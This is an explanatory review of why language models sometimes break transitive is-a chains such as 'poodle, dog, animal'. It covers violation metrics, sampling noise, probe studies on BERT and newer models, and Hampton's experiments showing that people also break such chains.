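# Logical incoherence and sampling noise in language models' taxonomic judgments

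## What a consistent taxonomy requires of a model's answers

A poodle is a dog, and a dog is an animal, so a poodle is an animal. Language models contain much knowledge of this kind, but they give it one answer at a time, and the answers are sometimes inconsistent. A model may answer yes to "Is a poodle a dog?" and "Is a dog an animal?", then no to "Is a poodle an animal?" Each question asks for an is-a judgment, a yes or no on whether one thing or category falls under another. Three linked questions (is X a Y, is Y a Z, is X a Z) form a chain, and a chain with the answers yes, yes, no is a broken chain.

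Before calling a broken chain a contradiction, a researcher has to settle what "is a" means in the three questions and how the model generated its answers.

### Membership and inclusion

WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton University in 1985, stores thousands of is-a links. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) places X under Y if native speakers accept the sentence "An X is a (kind of) Y". A maple is a kind of tree, and a tree is a kind of plant. The relation is transitive, so a maple is also a kind of plant. It is also asymmetrical, so a tree is not a kind of maple.

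The phrase "is a" covers more than this one relation. Ronald Brachman's 1983 article *What is-a is and isn't* catalogued the common interpretations of the is-a link and suggested breaking it into its component meanings. The distinction between an individual and a category matters most for chains. Early versions of WordNet stored "A heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman" in the same way, although "heroine" names a category and Rosa Parks was a person. Miller and Hristea (2006) describe in *WordNet Nouns* how they separated the two kinds of entry by hand, going through 24,073 sets of synonyms and tagging 7,671 as names of individuals.

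Set theory distinguishes membership from inclusion. Category A is included in category B when every member of A is also a member of B. Rosa Parks is a member of the category of women, while the category of heroines is included in it. The Open Logic Project's *Subsets and Power Sets* (2025), a chapter of an open textbook, gives the example that 2 is a member of the set of integers, while the set of even numbers is included in it.

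Inclusion is transitive. If every poodle is a dog and every dog is an animal, then any given poodle is a dog, and therefore an animal. Membership is not always transitive. *The Axiom of Extension*, the opening chapter of Paul Halmos's textbook *Naive Set Theory* (1960), mentions organisations whose members are themselves organisations. For example, a chess player can belong to a club, and the club to a federation of clubs, without the player being a member of the federation. Similarly, a model can correctly answer that Fido is a poodle and that the poodle is a dog breed, but that Fido is not a dog breed.

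A chain may still begin with an individual, as long as the link from Y to Z is inclusion. If Fido is a poodle and every poodle is a dog, then Fido is a dog.

People who build taxonomies also confuse categories with individuals. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) reports that this confusion is pervasive in Wikidata, a public knowledge base edited by volunteers. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) gives an example in which editors had placed "chemical element" under "concrete object". A chemical element such as mercury is a kind of stuff, and the concrete objects are particular samples of it. A test set drawn from such a source can therefore contain chains in which the first item should not be classed under the last.

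Inclusion is also antisymmetric, meaning that if A is included in B and B in A, they are the same category. If a model answers yes to both "Is every poodle a dog?" and "Is every dog a poodle?", its answers imply that there are no other dogs. A system that records only how closely two words are related can easily lose the direction of inclusion. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) points out that cosine similarity, a standard score for how alike two words' numerical representations are, is the same for dog and animal as for animal and dog.

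The transitive closure of a set of is-a links contains those links and every further link that follows from them. Suppose the stated links are that a poodle is a dog, a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. The closure adds that a poodle is a mammal, a poodle is an animal and a dog is an animal, which makes six links in total. A chain of ten categories has nine stated links and 45 in its closure, so 36 are implied but not stated. A model with a consistent taxonomy has to answer yes to the implied links as well as the stated ones.

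### The eight answer patterns

Three yes-or-no questions allow eight patterns of answers. For each pattern, the table gives three categories for which those answers are correct, if every question is taken to be about all members of the category.

| Is X a Y? | Is Y a Z? | Is X a Z? | X, Y and Z that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | poodle, dog, animal |
| yes | yes | no | none can |
| yes | no | yes | poodle, animal, dog |
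| yes | no | no | poodle, dog, cat |
| no | yes | yes | cat, dog, animal |
| no | yes | no | oak, dog, animal |
| no | no | yes | dog, plant, animal |
| no | no | no | dog, cat, oak |

A model can be asked whether A is a B, whether B is a C, and whether A is a C. Of the eight possible answer patterns, transitivity rules out only yes, yes, no. Each of the other seven is correct for some set of words. A model that answers no to all three questions for poodle, dog and animal is wrong each time, but its answers don't violate transitivity, because they would all be right for other words.

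This result depends on how the question is read. "Is a poodle a dog?" can be about every poodle or only about what poodles typically are, and the rule is looser under the second, generic reading. *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) stipulated that in its tests yes meant the statement held for every possible instance, and that the answer was otherwise no.

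### How an answer comes out of a model

A language model does not look up a stored yes or no. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate step then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the high scorers. If "yes" and "no" are the only live candidates, and the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by $d$, then at temperature $T$

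$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

With $d = 2$, the probability of yes is 0.88 at temperature 1, 0.98 at temperature 0.5 and 0.73 at temperature 2. The probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. The limiting case, always taking the highest-scoring token, is called greedy decoding. It removes the random choice but also hides how close the choice was, because a model with a probability of 0.51 for yes and a model with 0.99 both answer yes every time.

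Some researchers read the probabilities directly. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) had a question-answering model choose between "yes" and "no" and recorded both its choice and its confidence. Outsiders often have less control over current commercial models, and with some they cannot request greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had already dropped the setting, as Willison noted in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, support for request settings differs by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models.

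Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can differ from run to run. The probability of "yes" at the final step depends on the reasoning before it, so measuring it in a single run does not give the model's overall probability of answering "yes".

In every case, a researcher can ask the model the same question again. The question's yes-rate is the share of repeated askings in which the model answers yes. Suppose the question with a probability of 0.88 above is "Is a poodle an animal?" The model will answer no about one time in eight. Two researchers who each ask once will get different answers about 21% of the time, even if neither has made an error. A single answer is one draw from a distribution, so a lone no is possible whether the yes-rate is 0.88 or 0.05. This variation between answers to an identical prompt is called sampling noise.

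A yes-rate applies only to the prompt used to measure it. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues ask each is-a question in four forms. For example, they ask whether a surgeon is a medical specialist, is a type of medical specialist, is also a medical specialist, and whether every surgeon is a medical specialist. Differences between the answers to these forms are wording variation, which repeating a single form cannot reveal.

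The researcher must also decide whether to ask the three questions of a chain in separate calls or in one conversation. In separate calls the model has no access to its other answers, whereas in one conversation the earlier answers are part of the prompt and can influence the later ones. Kassner and colleagues found that their model normally accepted "A poodle is a dog" but rejected it when the prompt included the model's own earlier mistake, "A poodle is not a mammal". The two answers were then consistent with each other, but both were wrong. Separate calls are the better test of what the model answers unaided, while a single conversation tests whether it keeps to what it has already written. A consistency score from one arrangement therefore does not carry over to the other.

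### Counting violations

To score many chains at once, researchers state the rule as a constraint, which has a condition and a conclusion: if X is a Y and Y is a Z, then X is a Z. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, defined two measures. Global violation, written ρ, is the share of all cases in which the model breaks a constraint. Conditional violation, written τ, counts only the cases where the constraint has something to say:

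$$\tau = \frac{\text{constraints the model violates}}{\text{constraints whose condition the model affirms}}$$

Kassner and colleagues define consistency as 1 − τ. The answers in the five chains below are invented, and the correct answer to all fifteen questions is yes. A drupe is a fruit with a stone.

| X, Y, Z | Is X a Y? | Is Y a Z? | Is X a Z? | Condition affirmed | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
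| poodle, dog, animal | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| maple, tree, plant | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| pediatric surgeon, surgeon, medical specialist | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| peach, drupe, fruit | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| salmon, fish, animal | yes | no | no | no | no |

The model affirms the condition in three chains and violates the constraint in one of them, so τ is 1/3 and consistency is about 67%. Global violation is 1/5, or 20%. The two measures can differ widely in practice. Li and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on 100,000 triples of sentences, with rules about which sentences follow from or contradict which. After training on two full datasets, BERT had a global violation of 4.5% for transitivity but a conditional violation of 14.8%, because the conditions held in only about three triples out of ten. For comparison, a model that answered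 every is-a question by tossing a fair coin would break one chain in eight, giving a ρ of 12.5% and a τ of 50%.

The chain measure requires the model itself to affirm both links. Kassner and colleagues instead took most of their rules from an existing database. The rule "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" applied as soon as the model answered that X was a dog, whether or not it would also have answered that dogs have tails. The model could therefore violate a rule without contradicting any of its own answers.

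A model that answers no to all fifteen questions never affirms a condition, so it violates no rules and its global violation is 0. Its conditional violation is strictly 0 divided by 0, which a scoring program that only counts violations will report as perfect consistency. To discourage this outcome, Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the reverse direction, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or" some other animal with a tail. When a model answers no to every form of a question whose correct answer is yes, Uceda-Sosa and colleagues label the group of answers incomplete rather than inconsistent. A model that answers yes to everything also passes every transitivity test, and only questions whose correct answer is no will reveal the problem. A τ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many conditions it is based on and how the model answered some questions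 whose correct answer is no.

### Consistency and accuracy

Li and colleagues call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and call predictions inconsistent if they do not follow a known rule. In the five chains, the model got eleven of its fifteen answers right, an accuracy of 73%. Of its four errors, only the one about the poodle produces a violation; the other three, about the peach and the salmon, do not affect τ. Either of two changes would reduce τ to zero. Changing the last poodle answer to yes would raise the number of correct answers to twelve, while changing the answer to "Is a poodle a dog?" to no would lower it to ten.

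If the three questions have fixed meanings and concern inclusion, a broken chain contains at least one error, because the true answers never form one. The break does not show which answer is wrong. An unbroken chain can also contain errors. For example, a model that answers that dolphins are fish, that fish are cold-blooded animals and that dolphins are cold-blooded animals is consistent, but its first and third answers are wrong.

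A highly accurate model can also be inconsistent. Li and colleagues examined a BERT model that scored about 90% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then gave it new triples of sentences and selected those where the model judged that sentence P implied sentence H and that H contradicted sentence Z. In about 46% of the selected triples, the model failed to find that P contradicted Z. Training on more labelled examples made little difference. The conditional violation for transitivity was 14.8% whether the model had seen 5% of the examples or all of them. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the results are weak evidence about current ones, but accuracy and consistency need to be measured separately in any model.

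The broken poodle chain has four possible explanations. The "no" may be sampling noise on a question that the model usually answers "yes". The model may be using a generic reading, on which "yes" means only that dogs or poodles typically fit the description, and what is typical need not carry over from one link to the next. The answers may come from a mixture of coherent taxonomies that draw the boundaries of "animal" differently. Or the model may show stable incoherence, meaning that the chain stays broken when answers are averaged over repeated samples and wordings with the meaning of the terms held fixed.

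## How often models break is-a chains

Published rates of broken chains range from about 18% to over 70%. Two studies report a conditional violation rate. Others count mixed answers, wrong paths or missed contradictions, so their numbers are not comparable with that rate.

### BERT on true chains

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested whether BERT's internal representations respect transitivity. They used a probe, a simple separate classifier, to predict from BERT's internal vectors whether one word falls under another.

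BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, and WordNet gives many word senses an example sentence. Lin and Ng used these sentences to specify which sense of a word they meant. They randomly picked a sense at the bottom of WordNet's noun hierarchy, traced its path to the top, and drew a chain of three senses (A, B and C) from the path, such as humanoid, automaton and artifact. They took three true is-a pairs from each chain (A–B, B–C and A–C) and used senses from unrelated branches for the false pairs.

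To classify a pair of words, the probe joined their vectors end to end and found the most similar pair in its training data. It output yes if that pair was true. Lin and Ng trained it on three separate sets of 333 chains, each with an equal number of false pairs, and averaged the results over 666 test chains.

The probe accepted A–B in 63.1% of the test chains, B–C in 66.3% and A–C in 66.2%. Where it accepted both A–B and B–C, it accepted A–C 82.4% of the time, so the other 17.6% of those chains were broken.

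That rate means little without a baseline. If the probe's errors were independent, accepting the first two links would make no difference to the third, and the share of broken chains would be

$$P(\text{no to A–C} \mid \text{yes to A–B and B–C}) = 1 - 0.662 = 0.338$$

So independent errors would have broken about 34% of the eligible chains, nearly twice the observed share.

Shared words may explain part of the gap. The pair A–C has the same vector for A as A–B and the same vector for C as B–C. A probe could ignore the relation and accept any pair whose first word it classes as specific and whose second it classes as general. If it accepted poodle–dog and dog–animal, it would have classed "poodle" as specific and "animal" as general, so it would also accept poodle–animal. This probe would never break a chain, but it would also accept poodle–vehicle. It could do fairly well on Lin and Ng's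 data, because the first word is always lower in the hierarchy in the true pairs and not in the false ones. The actual probe did break chains, so it was not this simple, but it may have relied partly on the same shortcut.

The number of broken chains is also uncertain, because Lin and Ng do not report how many of the 666 chains met the condition. Based on the acceptance rates for the first two links, between 196 and 420 did, so roughly 35 to 74 chains broke.

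None of this was sampling noise, because BERT computes the same vector every time for the same sentence and the probe makes no random choice. The 82.4% figure varied with the training data, with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points across the three training sets. Lin and Ng do not report whether the same chains broke each time, or whether other example sentences would have changed the outcome. BERT dates from 2018, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

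### A stricter probe

The training data in Lin and Ng's study contained A–C pairs as well as A–B and B–C pairs. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, object that a probe can then learn transitivity from its training examples, regardless of what the language model has encoded. They trained their own probe only on direct links and tested it on indirect ones, from two to nine steps apart. They also kept the training words out of the test, citing earlier work by Ravichander and colleagues in which a probe of BERT scored above 90% when the lower word of a pair had appeared in training, but below 60%, close to chance, when neither word had.

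The test words came from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators had tagged words with their WordNet senses. The table gives the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that were right with the share of true cases it found. Cao and colleagues subtracted the score of an identical probe trained on random vectors, so zero means the probe did no better with the model's representations than with random vectors.

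| Source of the word vectors | Direct links | Indirect links |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ModernBERT | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| LLaDA 8B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| fastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.12 | −0.06 |

The scores fell as the distance grew, and even Llama's dropped below zero at nine steps. Cao and colleagues did not select the chains whose direct links the probe had accepted, so these scores are not violation rates. The probe also read only the final layer, and it did poorly on direct links too. Llama 3.1 might answer "Is a poodle an animal?" correctly even though this probe cannot find the link in its vectors. The study still weakens the case for reading Lin and Ng's 82.4% as evidence that BERT had encoded transitivity.

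### Chains of random words

Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, found a far higher rate. They trained a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, to recognise when one word names a broader category than another. They drew random triples of words from a standard test set, kept those where the model predicted the first two is-a links, and checked whether it also predicted the third. The predictions broke the chain in 72.3% of cases in English, 71.3% in German, 60.6% in Chinese and 74.1% in Italian.

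All of Lin and Ng's chains were true, so answering no to the third question was always an error. In a random triple, the third link is usually false, so no is usually the right answer. A model can then break the chain through an error on the first link while answering the third question correctly. For example, it might wrongly accept that a cherry is a dog, correctly accept that a dog is an animal, and correctly deny that a cherry is an animal.

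The chance baseline also differs. If the model accepted 10% of random word pairs, independent answers would break 90% of the eligible chains, and a break rate of 72.3% would be better than chance. Manino and colleagues do not report the share of random pairs the model accepted. Their test needs no answer key because it checks only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, but the high break rate may mostly reflect false positives on the first two links.

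### Nine open models and the medical specialists

Probes and purpose-built classifiers give only indirect evidence about models that answer questions. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues asked nine openly available models yes-or-no questions, including Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral. All of these models have long been superseded.

The questions came from a small hierarchy of medical specialists extracted from Wikidata. In one path, an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a pediatric surgeon, a pediatric surgeon is a surgeon, and a surgeon is a medical specialist. The researchers grouped the questions into 119 clusters, each with a single correct answer, and called a cluster inconsistent if a model answered yes to some of its questions and no to others. Of these clusters, 96 tested single links, real or false, and another 12 tested paths, using links that follow from others.

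The remaining 11 clusters tested whether models apply a category's properties to its subcategories. For example, if a surgeon's field of occupation is surgery and an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a surgeon, then that person's field should also be surgery.

The models knew the vocabulary. No model got every question wrong in more than about 4% of the single-link clusters. The table shows how many path and property clusters were inconsistent, first with a simple prompt and then with relevant facts added to it.

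| Model | Paths, of 12 | Paths with facts | Properties, of 11 | Properties with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Flan-UL2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Falcon 180B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, compressed version | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

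With the simple prompt, the models were inconsistent on 17% to 33% of the path clusters and 36% to 55% of the property clusters. A cluster counts as inconsistent when a model violates transitivity or when it answers two wordings of one link differently. The published figures do not separate the two, so they do not give the rate of broken chains.

Grouping the questions also magnifies small error rates. If a model had an independent 5% chance of getting each answer wrong, about 19% of clusters of four questions would contain both a yes and a no. Most of these models failed on slightly fewer, two of the 12 path clusters (17%).

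Random error does not explain the pattern across models very well, though. Seven of the nine models failed on exactly two path clusters, and seven failed on exactly four property clusters. Independent errors would probably have produced more varied counts. A few questions may have been hard or ambiguous for nearly every model, but Uceda-Sosa and colleagues do not report which clusters failed. The property questions could be ambiguous because, as the researchers acknowledge, a more specific answer for the orthopedic pediatric surgeon's field would be orthopedic pediatric surgery. A model could therefore deny that the field is surgery while still accepting that an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a surgeon.

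The models also had to apply the hierarchy in ten short scenarios. Each scenario stated a policy, such as a rule that only surgeons must work no more than four days a week, and the models had to say how it applied to seven kinds of specialist. The best models each got 19 of the 140 answers wrong. Among them, the instruction-tuned Mixtral was inconsistent in four of the ten scenarios and Mistral 7B in six. If the 19 errors had fallen at random, about nine scenarios would have contained at least one, so the errors were concentrated in particular policies.

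### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

If a model breaks a chain because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should help. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues turned the questions the models had answered incorrectly into statements, such as "every orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon", and added the same statements to every model's prompt.

The path results improved sharply. Eight of the nine models had no inconsistent clusters left, but Flan-T5-XL went from two to three. Property inheritance improved less, and four models still failed on three clusters. Across all 119 clusters, the share that was inconsistent or entirely wrong fell for every model. The range across models went from 9–41% to 5–14%.

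The added statements came from the test questions themselves, so the second round shows that the models could usually copy or apply a stated fact. It does not show that they had lacked the fact before, because stating it could also help a model that had already learned it but used it unreliably. The remaining failures are more informative, since a lack of the stated facts cannot explain them.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller hierarchy from personal finance, a single path that starts from home equity loans. Flan-T5-XXL's share of inconsistent clusters fell from 30% to 12%, but Mistral 7B's rose from 1% to 7%. By the paper's overall measure, five of the nine models got worse, each by two to five of the 84 clusters. The separate figures for inconsistent clusters rose for only three of those five, so the extent of the harm is unclear. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues warn that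 the changes may not be statistically significant. Still, added facts did not reliably help models that already had few inconsistencies.

### Whole paths in later models

Studies published in 2025 often report hierarchical consistency, the share of items for which a model answers correctly at every level of a taxonomic path. For a Boston terrier, the levels might be terrier, dog, mammal and animal.

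*The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) used this measure on models that accept images and, in a text-only test, on the language models inside them. Four open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 11.6% and 69.9%, depending on the model and the taxonomy. The lowest score was on a six-level animal taxonomy, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 96.9%.

GPT-4o did much worse when it had to classify photographs of those animals. It chose the right species from four options 63.8% of the time but got the whole path right only 43.0% of the time. So when it had the species right, it still made a mistake at a higher level in about a third of cases (1 − 43.0/63.8). These mistakes resemble broken is-a chains, but the test can't confirm that they are, because Tan and colleagues asked the model to place each photograph at every level and did not ask whether the species belonged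 to the higher category. GPT-4o's better result on text suggests that it usually had the taxonomic knowledge but failed to apply it to the images.

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) examines the difference between knowing a taxonomy and using it. The study compared seven text-only models with versions of the same models trained further on images. All the models had 7 to 11 billion parameters, and all the questions were in text.

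One test gave the model a written description of a scene and asked, for example, whether the scene contained any dogs. Further questions replaced "dogs" with each higher category, such as "mammals". Every question came with four others about things not in the scene, and the model had to answer all five correctly to pass a level. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchical consistency may be too strict a measure. With four levels, a model must give 20 correct answers to pass one item. A model that is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 67% of such items. It could fail an item without breaking a chain, for instance by wrongly answering that the scene contains fruit.

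The image-trained version outperformed its text-only partner in six of the seven model pairs. Qin and colleagues then asked the models directly about 276 pairs of categories, with questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" Most of the models did well, and in most model pairs the two versions performed about equally. The text-only models had therefore failed more often on the scenes without being noticeably less accurate about the category links. A low hierarchical consistency score can result from other demands of the task as well as from gaps in a model's taxonomy.

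### Frontier models and explicit contradictions

*LogiConBench* (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, which were among the strongest available in 2025. Its questions test general logic, not is-a chains. A program generates sets of two to five statements linked by "and", "or", "not" and "if", and works out which combinations of true and false are possible.

In the easiest task, the model is given the statements, each labeled true or false, and must decide whether the labels contradict one another. Without worked examples, GPT-5 was right 90% of the time with two statements and 88% with five. In a harder task, the model had to list every combination of labels that contained no contradiction. GPT-5 did best, but even with worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, its list was exactly right about 34% of the time on average. Most other models were below 1%.

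*LogiConBench* presents the statements together and requires the model to reason about them, so these results do not show that GPT-5 contradicts itself about poodles. A model could detect every contradiction in the benchmark and still give inconsistent answers in separate calls, or it could enumerate truth values badly and still have a perfectly consistent taxonomy.

*LogiConBench* also reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast exceed 95% accuracy on older consistency datasets, including the one from Kassner and colleagues' BeliefBank study. Together with GPT-4o's 96.9%, this suggests that frontier models were making few errors on familiar categories by 2025, although these figures are accuracies rather than violation rates.

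A short search found no study that repeatedly sampled a current frontier model's answers about taxonomic chains, though one may exist. Without such a study, there is no sound estimate of how often these models break chains.

### How the designs compare

The table sets out whether each study repeated its questions, varied their wording and fixed the senses of the words.

| Study | What it counts | Repeated answers | Varied wording | Fixed word senses |
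|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Ng | broken chains | not needed: the probe makes no random choice | no | yes, by example sentences |
| Manino and colleagues | broken chains | none reported | no | no |
| Uceda-Sosa and colleagues | clusters with mixed answers | none reported | yes, four forms | only by the medical or financial setting |
| Tan and colleagues | fully correct paths | none reported | yes, for the image questions | partly, by the answer options |
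| Qin and colleagues | fully correct paths | none reported | no paraphrases of the same question | partly, by the scene description |
| *LogiConBench* | correct judgments about contradictions | no, one round at temperature 0 where the model allowed it | yes, some statements reworded | no, and less relevant to its task |
| Cao and colleagues | indirect links found by a probe | no answers sampled | words appear in many sentences | yes, by annotators' tags |

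The two studies that firmly fixed word senses used probes, so they did not test the answers a model gives users. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues tested such answers in several wordings, but they do not report yes-rates or which wording produced the disagreement, so the cause of an inconsistent cluster is unclear.

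## When a broken chain is not a contradiction

People break is-a chains too, sometimes for good reasons. Most English speakers would agree that a chair is a kind of furniture. Many would accept that a car seat is a kind of chair, yet deny that a car seat is furniture. In the early 1980s the psychologist James Hampton looked for chains like this and found that people broke them systematically.

### Hampton's experiments

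In the early 1980s, psychologists generally assumed that "robins are birds" meant that the class of robins lies inside the class of birds. Hampton (1982) tested this assumption with chains of three categories in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*.

For the first experiment, Hampton chose five middle categories (beds, chairs, lamps, shelves and cases) and wrote 16 descriptions of objects for each. Twenty students filled in questionnaires, rating on a seven-point scale whether each object belonged to its middle category, then whether the objects and the middle categories were furniture. Hampton counted ratings of 1 to 3 as yes and 5 to 7 as no.

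Hampton kept the cases in which a student had rated the middle category as furniture. In 22% of them (287 cases), the student accepted the object as a member of the middle category but denied that it was furniture.

Hampton picked the objects to produce the effect, so this figure does not estimate how often people break chains in ordinary life. About a quarter of the objects were meant to belong to the middle category but not to furniture, so the expected rate was 25%. The experiment tested whether the students shared Hampton's intuitions, and on the whole they did.

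The students accepted both links in 848 cases and broke the chain in 287 of them, a conditional violation rate (τ) of 34%.

The second experiment extended the test to eight general categories, including machines, pets, sports and kitchen utensils. Twenty-two students judged 14 middle categories and 121 objects, again chosen to produce the effect. The students broke the chain in 21.2% of the relevant cases (509), or 36% of those in which they had accepted both links. The rate ranged from 2% for one kind of tool to 44% for knives as kitchen utensils. This time the students rated the middle categories both before and after judging all the awkward objects, and their second ratings were no less confident.

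The effect was strong for some objects. Of the 20 students who judged the car seat, ten called it a chair but not furniture, and eight called it both. All 20 accepted that a deck-chair was a chair, but seven denied that it was furniture. All 15 students who consistently rated mirrors as furniture said that a car's wing mirror was a mirror but not furniture.

Random slips would have fallen on different objects for different people. Hampton checked this with a split-half correlation, which compares two halves of the data. In both experiments, the same objects tended to break the chain in each half, except among shelves, vegetables and saws. However, Hampton did not ask any student about the same object twice, so the result shows that certain objects reliably break the chain across a group, but not that one person would give the same answer again.

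### Typical chairs and all chairs

Hampton concluded that the students took a true category statement to be one that is "generally speaking, typically true", which is the generic reading. People can accept that chairs are furniture although they know about car seats, just as they accept that fruit grows on trees although they know about strawberries.

A car seat can then be a chair and still be one of the exceptions, so answering yes, yes, no is consistent. Hampton did not think the students were illogical. He expected most of them to say no if asked whether all chairs are furniture, but he did not ask them.

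Hampton explained the answers with prototype theory, which Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis had developed in the 1970s. According to this theory, people represent a category by a cluster of typical features, with no strict rule for membership. They count something as a member if it is similar enough to the cluster.

Suppose that two shared features are enough for one thing to count as a kind of another. Like a chair, a car seat has a back and people sit on it, so it counts as a chair. Like other furniture, a chair has legs and stands in a home, so it counts as furniture. But a car seat has no legs and does not stand in a home, so it shares neither of the features that link chairs to furniture and does not count as furniture. Similarity is not transitive, as Jönsson and Hampton (2006) point out in *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy*, so judgments based on it need not be transitive either.

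Similarity does not account for every category judgment. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998), Hampton reanalysed older data on hundreds of items. People were more likely to accept an item as a member of a category the more typical it was, but some items departed systematically from this pattern. Looking like a member of the category tended to raise an item's typicality, while having the underlying nature of one tended to raise the share of people who accepted it. A whale, for instance, looks like a fish, but most people know it isn't one.

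### Ambiguous and metaphorical words

A simpler explanation for some of the broken chains is that the middle word changes meaning between the first link and the second. "Lamp" may have a broad meaning that covers car headlights and a narrower one for the lamps people put in living rooms. Calling a rocky ledge a shelf may be a metaphor. If so, the two links don't form a real chain, and there is no contradiction.

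Hampton tested this objection on the students who had not broken the chain. If "lamp" is ambiguous, those students should have kept to a single meaning. They had accepted that lamps are furniture, so that meaning would have been the household one, and they should have denied both that a headlight is a lamp and that it is furniture.

Hampton applied the test to the 44 objects that had broken the chain for between 25% and 75% of the students:

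| Is the object in the middle category? | Is it in the general category? | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 379 |
| yes | yes | 232 |
| no | no | 230 |
| no | yes | 23 |

Apart from the broken chains, yes and yes was as common an answer as no and no, whereas the ambiguity account predicts that nearly all of these answers should be no and no. Most objects drew mainly one of these two pairs, so Hampton concluded that ambiguity or metaphor could explain no more than half of the objects. When he removed the objects that ambiguity or metaphor could explain, the rest still broke the chain consistently, although five middle categories in the second experiment had too few objects left to check.

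The test covers ambiguity only in the middle word, but "furniture" can also have a broad and a narrow meaning. A student who used the broad meaning for chairs and the narrow one for car seats would break the chain. A student who kept to the broad meaning would answer yes and yes, the pattern Hampton took as evidence against ambiguity. A tester therefore has to fix the meaning of all three terms.

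Another objection is that people may classify a car seat as a chair when a questionnaire asks, but would never call it one in conversation. Hampton (2007), in *Stability in Concepts and Evaluating the Truth of Generic Statements*, replied that the effect does not depend on car seats. People do call Big Ben a clock, and 14 of the 15 students who rated clocks as furniture denied that Big Ben was furniture.

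### Borderline members and changed answers

A car seat is a borderline chair, and people's answers about borderline members are unstable. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students judge 540 item-category pairs in two separate sessions. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On intermediate items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their minds. They changed 12% of their answers overall and 22% for borderline items, according to the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories*.

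Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, suggest that people work out these answers on the spot from a small sample of clues. Someone deciding whether an olive is a fruit might compare it with an apple, then think of a plum, then remember that people don't usually put olives in fruit salad. On another day, other clues may come to mind. If 70% of the available clues favour yes and a person goes by the majority of seven chosen at random, the answer will be no about 13% of the time.

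People still answer inconsistently when they are allowed to say "maybe". Hampton reports an experiment in which 58 students judged 132 items twice, two weeks apart. One group could answer only yes or no, while the other could also say "maybe". The first group repeated 83.2% of its answers, and the second repeated 83.7% of its yes and no answers. In a smaller replication, students who called an item borderline had only a 20% chance of giving the same answer at the retest. An "unsure" option in a test of a language model may therefore fail to separate borderline items from clear ones.

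A changed answer can have two causes. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) distinguishes ambiguity, where people apply different criteria, from vagueness, where they apply the same criterion with different cut-offs. One person may think that a sport has to be strenuous, and another that it needs rules and competition. The first will accept hiking more readily than darts, and the second will do the opposite. Two people who both want exertion may still disagree about whether hiking involves enough of it.

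The order in which people accept items can show whether the cut-off or the criterion has changed. If only the cut-off moves, items enter and leave the category in a fixed order, so a stricter person drops darts before hiking. If the criterion changes, the order changes too. Verheyen and Storms built a statistical model on this principle. It sorts people into groups, gives each group its own ordering of the items, and gives each person a cut-off. The further an item lies above a person's cut-off, the more likely that person is to say yes.

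In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) had sixty students judge items in six categories twice, about a month apart. The students changed 16% of their answers for the three ordinary categories (fish, sports and tools). The model put 73% of the students in a different group the second time for at least one of the six categories, which suggests that their criterion had changed and not just their cut-off. The 73% figure probably overstates how common such changes are, because Verheyen and colleagues had selected categories in which earlier work had found two groups.

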